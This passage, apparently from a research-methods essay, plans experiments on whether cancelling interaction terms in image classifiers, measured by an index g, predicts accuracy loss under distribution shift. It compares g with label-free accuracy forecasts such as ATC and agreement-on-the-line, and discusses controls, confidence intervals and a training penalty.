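| 5. Compare many networks on natural shifts | one jump does not show that cancellation predicts failure | a training setting such as the learning rate explains the correlation |
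| 6. Train networks to have more or less cancellation | a good predictor need not be a cause | the index stays the same, or other properties change with it |

### Fixing the choices first

There are 54 versions of the same measurement if you can choose from three baselines, three output scales, two coordinate systems and three ways of grouping pixels. Someone who tries them all will probably find one with heavy cancellation. A plan for the bird classifier could instead specify ten image regions that can change separately, the average colour as the baseline, the log odds of the correct class as the output, and 200 held-out summer photographs.

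A suitable index is

g = (average Walsh gross strength) / (average of |v(N) − v(∅)|),

where both averages cover the same photographs. On an input with all features present, g is about 50 for the fragile function f but about 1 for the harmless ten-way OR, although both have a cancellation ratio close to 0. Walsh gross strength also never exceeds AND gross strength, because an AND term of order k contributes only 1/2^k of its size to each of its 2^k subsets. The AND cancellation ratio, computed from the same averages, is therefore at most 1/g. A large g guarantees heavy cancellation in AND coordinates, but heavy cancellation there does not guarantee a large g.

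The index divides one average by another because ratios for single inputs can become unstable. In one version of the ratio-based statistic that Rahimimovassagh and colleagues audited, the standard deviation was 14 times the mean because the mean was close to zero.

### Subtracting noise without losing the fragile terms

We can estimate the noise by measuring the same network twice with independent errors, for example by using a different random set of replacement patches each time. The difference between the two sets of Walsh coefficients contains only error. The gross strength of this difference, divided by √2, estimates the gross strength of the errors in one measurement. Subtracting that from the measured gross strength gives a cautious estimate of the true gross strength, because errors can add at most their own gross strength.

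Averaging the coefficients over five training seeds gives the terms that the networks share, and the remainder is specific to each network. Fragile opposing terms could well be in that remainder, so discarding it as noise would be a mistake. The plan should report g for each network and for the average.

Step 3 fits an increasing curve to half of the masked outputs, checks it on the other half, and then repeats the calculation. If g falls to about 1, the output scale explains the cancellation. There is also little reason to continue if the AND terms cancel but g was small to begin with.

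### Breaking the correlation

Suppose the large terms that remain are the two in f, which differ only in the yellow breast and the green leaves. We next count how often one of these features appears without the other in the training data. If this almost never happens, we can use the terms to write down a prediction before testing it. The output should rise from about 1 to about 50 when the leaves are missing, and fall to about −49 when the yellow breast is missing.

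The test should use real photographs of both combinations, since masked images are also unfamiliar inputs. It needs two controls. One is a pair of features that are equally correlated but have no opposing terms. The other is a second network with similar accuracy and a small g. If both networks fail equally on the winter photographs, the broken correlation caused the failures and the cancellation didn't add to them.

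The second network matters because accuracy can collapse under distribution shift without canceling terms. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shape determined the class, while colour matched the class in up to 98% of the training examples and mismatched it at the same rate in the test data. At 98%, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 14% on the test data, while that of a classifier that used only shape stayed near 85%.

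The test should record accuracy as well as the output. If the output is the log odds of the correct class, a jump from 1 to 50 makes the network overconfident, but its prediction is still correct.

A handful of photographs is too few for a reliable test. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the validation data had only two examples of each rare combination. The validation scores were much too high and sometimes led to the wrong choice of training settings. If a network gets two out of two right, its true accuracy could still be as low as 16%, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval. For 50 out of 50, the lower limit is 93%.

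### Forecasts that need no labels

Measuring cancellation would be useful in practice only if it improved on simpler ways to predict accuracy after a shift. Several methods predict that accuracy using unlabeled data from the new setting.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ordinary validation examples below it equals the network's error rate on those examples. If a network gets 10% of summer photographs wrong, the threshold is set so that 10% of them fall below it. If 25% of winter photographs fall below the same threshold, ATC predicts 75% accuracy on them. They also prove that no such method can work for every shift without further assumptions, because the same unlabeled inputs could have different correct labels.

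Another method, from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), compares how often pairs of networks give the same answer on ordinary data and on shifted data. After a probit transform, which stretches percentages near 0 and 100, plotting one rate against the other often gives a straight line. When it does, the networks' accuracies on the two kinds of data lie on nearly the same line. For photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line predicts that a network with 95% ordinary accuracy will score 88.3%, and the line through the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

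This method has a built-in check, because its forecast is unreliable when the agreement values are widely scattered around the line. The method also works with saved copies from a single training run, though slightly less well. The full version had an average error of 1.3 percentage points on satellite images, where the agreement values stayed close to the line, and 5.5 points on images of cancer tissue, where they did not. ATC's errors were 1.5 and 11.9 points, respectively.

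*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of forecasting a model's accuracy, using 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast and true accuracy for some of the datasets.

| Dataset | What changes | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | background | 0.97 | 0.93 |
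| iWildCam | camera location | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17 | source of tissue images | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Waterbirds | birds on unusual backgrounds | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| CelebA | blond men, rare in training | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert | demographic group | 0.05 | −0.53 |

The last three datasets break a strong correlation in the training data. On CelebA, networks learn to associate blond hair with women and then confidently misclassify blond men, which makes methods based on confidence unreliable. A method that uses the change in average confidence ranked the Waterbirds networks well (0.83) but scored −0.75 on CheXpert. The warning is about datasets like these, and they are also where measuring cancellation could add the most to existing methods.

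Newer methods have made modest progress. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds the predictions of CLIP, a general model trained on captioned images. Its average error over 18 tests was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method and about 8.5 for ATC. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts confidence separately for each class and combines several confidence scores. It reports 43% less error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks.

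Measuring accuracy on a few newly labeled examples is a strong alternative. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) tried to predict language models' accuracy by analyzing which parts of the input the models relied on, and found that accuracy on a few labeled examples was a surprisingly strong baseline. If a network is right 80% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 25 randomly chosen, labeled photographs is off by about 6 points on average, and one from 100 is off by about 3.

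One possible advantage of cancellation is that g needs no data from the new setting, but some other measures don't either. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) measures how a network arranges ordinary examples internally, and finds that this predicts which saved copies of the network will do better on corrupted images.

### Testing prediction across networks

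Step 5 needs networks that differ in architecture, training settings and seed, with several seeds for each combination of architecture and settings. For each network, the researcher records g, the average order of the terms, average confidence, ordinary accuracy, the label-free forecasts, and accuracy on several natural shifts. The researcher then tests whether g still predicts accuracy on the shifted data when the other quantities are held fixed.

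A partial correlation answers this for one control variable z:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz)·r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)).

Suppose g has a correlation of −0.50 with shifted accuracy and −0.60 with ordinary accuracy, and the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.80. Controlling for ordinary accuracy, the partial correlation between g and shifted accuracy is (−0.50 + 0.48)/0.48, or −0.04. Networks that are less accurate on ordinary data also tend to do worse under shift, and g adds almost nothing to that prediction. With several controls, we can regress both g and shifted accuracy on all of them and correlate the residuals. The controls have to include order because cancellation usually rises with it.

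Whether to control for confidence is harder to decide. Large opposing terms may do harm by making a network overconfident, and holding confidence fixed would then hide part of their effect, so it is best to report the result both with and without this control.

The choice of shift also matters, because cancellation can add little when ordinary accuracy already predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly. Among the networks that Baek and colleagues studied, ordinary accuracy explained 99.9% of the variance in shifted accuracy, on the probit scale, for CIFAR-10.1, a new collection of images similar to CIFAR-10. For the tissue images, it explained only 26%.

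Earlier warning signs have failed this kind of test. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) examined sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Sharpness correlated mainly with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases sharper networks had lower error on shifted data.

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) studied a measure of how irregularly the parameters move late in training in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*. In one image classifier, the measure's rank correlation with the gap between training and test accuracy was 0.85, but the ratio of learning rate to batch size had a stronger correlation, −0.98. Across their experiments, the learning rate could explain the measure's apparent success at most batch sizes. The measure also failed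 to identify some networks that generalized badly because the researchers had given them poor starting parameters. Including a few such networks in step 5 would be a useful stress test.

Controlling for every training setting is difficult. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) proposed checking whether a measure still carries information about generalization when some of the settings are known. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) objects that this check fixes only two settings at a time, so the others can still produce an association between the measure and generalization. Fixing all of them, however, would leave no variation to study. Training several networks with different random seeds for each combination of settings avoids this problem, because networks that share every setting can still differ in g.

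Finally, the researcher should test a forecast on data that was not used to build it. The researcher can fit one model that uses the existing forecasts and another that also uses g, then compare their errors on training combinations and shifts left out of the fit. If g does not reduce the error, it adds nothing useful to the existing methods.

### How many networks are enough

With 60 independent networks, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.51, so the true relationship could be negligible or fairly strong. To compute the interval, we convert the correlation r to ½·ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which gives 0.310, add and subtract 1.96/√(60 − 3), or 0.260, and convert the two results back to correlations.

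| Independent networks | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.30 |
|---|---|
| 30 | −0.07 to 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| 320 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

Each control variable has about the same effect as removing one network. A more serious problem is that networks with the same architecture and settings resemble each other. Suppose 60 networks come from 12 combinations of architecture and settings, with five seeds each, and the combination explains 80% of the variance in both g and shifted accuracy. The 60 networks then provide about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly −0.21 to 0.68. *ODP-Bench* has only 30 networks, from six combinations, for each of Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, so those networks alone would not be enough to answer the question.

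The interval therefore has to be computed by resampling whole combinations. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem this way. It compares 703 pairs of language models, but each model appears in 37 of them, so the analysis resamples models rather than pairs.

Small samples are less of a problem when the effect is large. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found a correlation of −0.71 between an internal measure and accuracy in 52 networks from 13 architecture families, after controlling for size. Even if each family counts as only one independent observation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.91 to −0.23, which excludes zero.

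### A training penalty on cancellation

Correlations cannot show whether reducing cancellation would help. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* changed the complexity of interactions without controlling cancellation, so the missing experiment does the reverse. A possible training loss is

L = classification loss + λ·(log g − log g*)² + μ·Σ (s_k − s_k*)²,

where g* is the target for the index, s_k is the share of AND gross strength at order k, and s_k* is that share in an ordinarily trained network. The weights λ and μ set how strictly training enforces the two targets.

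One group of networks would have a g* of half the ordinary value, another the ordinary value, and a third twice the ordinary value. All three groups would receive the same masked images, so exposure to masking could not explain a difference between them. Penalizing g rather than the cancellation ratio also lets networks rely on either of two redundant clues, which may help when one disappears.

With six variables, each image needs 64 masked runs. Applying the extra terms to four images in a batch of 256 adds 256 runs, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Networks could meet the target only for the regions and baseline used in training, so the researcher should measure g again with different regions and a different baseline. The groups should also end up with similar accuracy and confidence on ordinary images. If more cancellation lowers accuracy on ordinary and shifted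 images by the same amount, the result supports the claim about overfitting but not the one about distribution shift.

| Does g improve forecasts in step 5? | Does raising g lower shifted accuracy in step 6? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | supports the warning |
| yes | no | g is a useful sign of some other fault, and reducing it will not help |
| no | yes | cancellation does harm, but ordinary networks differ too little in it, or other faults matter more |
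| no | no | evidence against the warning for these networks and shifts |

A finding of no effect is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. If accuracy under shift varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, ten networks per group give a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.9 points for the difference in mean accuracy between two groups. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point takes about 32 networks per group. The researcher should decide before training what the smallest difference that matters is.
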